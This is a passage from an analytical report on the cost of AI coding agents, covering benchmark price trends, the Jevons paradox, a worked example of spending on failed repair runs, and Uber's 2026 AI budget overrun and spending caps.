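The cost per solved checkpoint doesn't steadily rise or fall in either family. GPT-5.5 solved the most checkpoints but cost more per solved checkpoint than the three earlier GPT models. Each row is based on only 16 to 29 solved checkpoints and on the model's best run, so the small differences mean little.

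### Falling prices

Prices for a fixed level of performance have dropped very quickly outside coding. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years.

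The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, none of which tests whether a model can repair software projects. Repair involves running tests, reading failures and paying to resend a long history of earlier attempts, which answering a multiple-choice question doesn't require, so the cost of a repair could fall much more slowly.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did include SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked SWE-bench tasks. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

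log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. Since the price includes failed attempts, and the same score means the same number of solved tasks, the cost per solved task changes at the same rate.

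On the other benchmarks, the price of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year for the models with the best combinations of price and score. The estimate for SWE-bench looked similar, but it came from only 21 prices for 19 models, and its uncertainty range includes no decline.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at the price of running each benchmark without holding the score fixed. For SWE-bench, that price stayed roughly constant between April 2024 and late 2025. They attribute such results to larger models and longer reasoning, which offset the savings from lower prices. A user who always switched to the newest model might therefore have paid about as much per attempt as before, but solved more tasks.

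### How spending can rise while fixes get cheaper

The consultancy Bain estimates that token costs halved in the year from December 2024 while token use grew by 450% (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*), which would mean that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal even though steam engines had become more efficient.

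Harder tasks and higher spending caps can add to the effect of greater use of coding agents. Suppose a company gave its agent 1,000 easy failures last year. The agent fixed 80% of them for $1 each and spent the full $3 cap on each of the others. This year, it fixes 90% of easy failures for 50 cents each. But the company also raises the cap to $6, triples the number of easy failures and adds 1,000 hard ones, of which the agent fixes 40% for $2 each.

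| | Last year, easy | This year, easy | This year, hard | This year, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures attempted | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Not fixed | 20% | 10% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Total spending | $1,400 | $3,150 | $4,400 | $7,550 |
| Spent on failed runs | 43% | 57% | 82% | 72% |
| Cost per fix, failed runs included | $1.75 | $1.17 | $11.00 | $2.44 |

The agent fixes more of the easy failures, the only kind it attempted in both years, at two thirds of the old cost per fix. But the company's total spending rises more than fivefold, and the share of failures left unfixed, the share of spending on failed runs and the overall average cost per fix all go up. Anyone who saw only the company's totals would probably conclude that the agent had got worse.

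Switching to a better model can have a similar effect. *SWE Atlas* (2026) evaluates agents on answering questions about code and writing tests. Gemini 3 Flash passed about 15% of the tasks at $0.35 per task, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40% at $1.90, so each success cost about $2.30 with Gemini 3 Flash and $4.75 with GPT-5.4. The better model's average cost per success is higher partly because it also solves tasks that the cheaper one can't.

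### What Uber's bill does and doesn't establish

Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after encouraging employees to use AI coding tools, with a leaderboard that ranked teams by total use (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). If Uber had planned to spend the money evenly over the year, it was spending about three times as fast as planned.

People who compete over how much they use a tool will use it more whether or not it gets stuck. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the company's use of these tools with more useful features for customers. That is a reason to doubt the value of the work, but it doesn't show that agents fail to converge, because an agent can pass every test on the first attempt and still build something nobody needs.

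Uber responded by capping each employee's spending at $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In August 2026, Uber reported that weekly users of its agents had grown sevenfold since February and weekly requests 9.4-fold, while total AI spending had been fairly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost per session had fallen by 52% from its peak in June.

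This is good evidence that Uber's agents became cheaper to run, but weaker evidence about the cost of a fix. Uber calculates its spending by multiplying the number of people who use the agents by how many sessions each person starts, how many turns a session takes, how many requests each turn needs, how many tokens a request uses and what a token costs. None of these six numbers measures whether a session succeeded. Suppose each session tries to fix one failure. If the cost per session halves but the success rate drops from 80% to 40%, the cost per fix is unchanged. Measuring from a peak also makes the saving look larger than measuring from an average month would.

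The savings came mainly from fewer turns, fewer requests and fewer input tokens per request, according to QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), a summary of an Uber engineer's talk. Some of the removed turns may have been unproductive test-fix rounds, but the summary doesn't separate them from other overhead. Uber also chooses models with a benchmark built from 1,075 of its own merged changes, which could serve as the fixed set of tasks in a study of trends.

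### Spending by outcome

No company appears to have published figures for late 2026 that separate successful runs from failed ones, which are needed to tell whether failed loops take a growing share of spending. Uber's session dashboard flags more than a dozen kinds of wasted spending, but the published totals combine sessions that fixed something with sessions that didn't. Google reports how many of FlowAgent's attempts succeeded, but gives only one token total for all attempts.

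A single new figure would not be enough to show a trend either. In the multi-hunk study, failed repairs accounted for 13% to 88% of spending on the same set of bugs, depending on the agent, so that share could change greatly at a company just because it switched agents.
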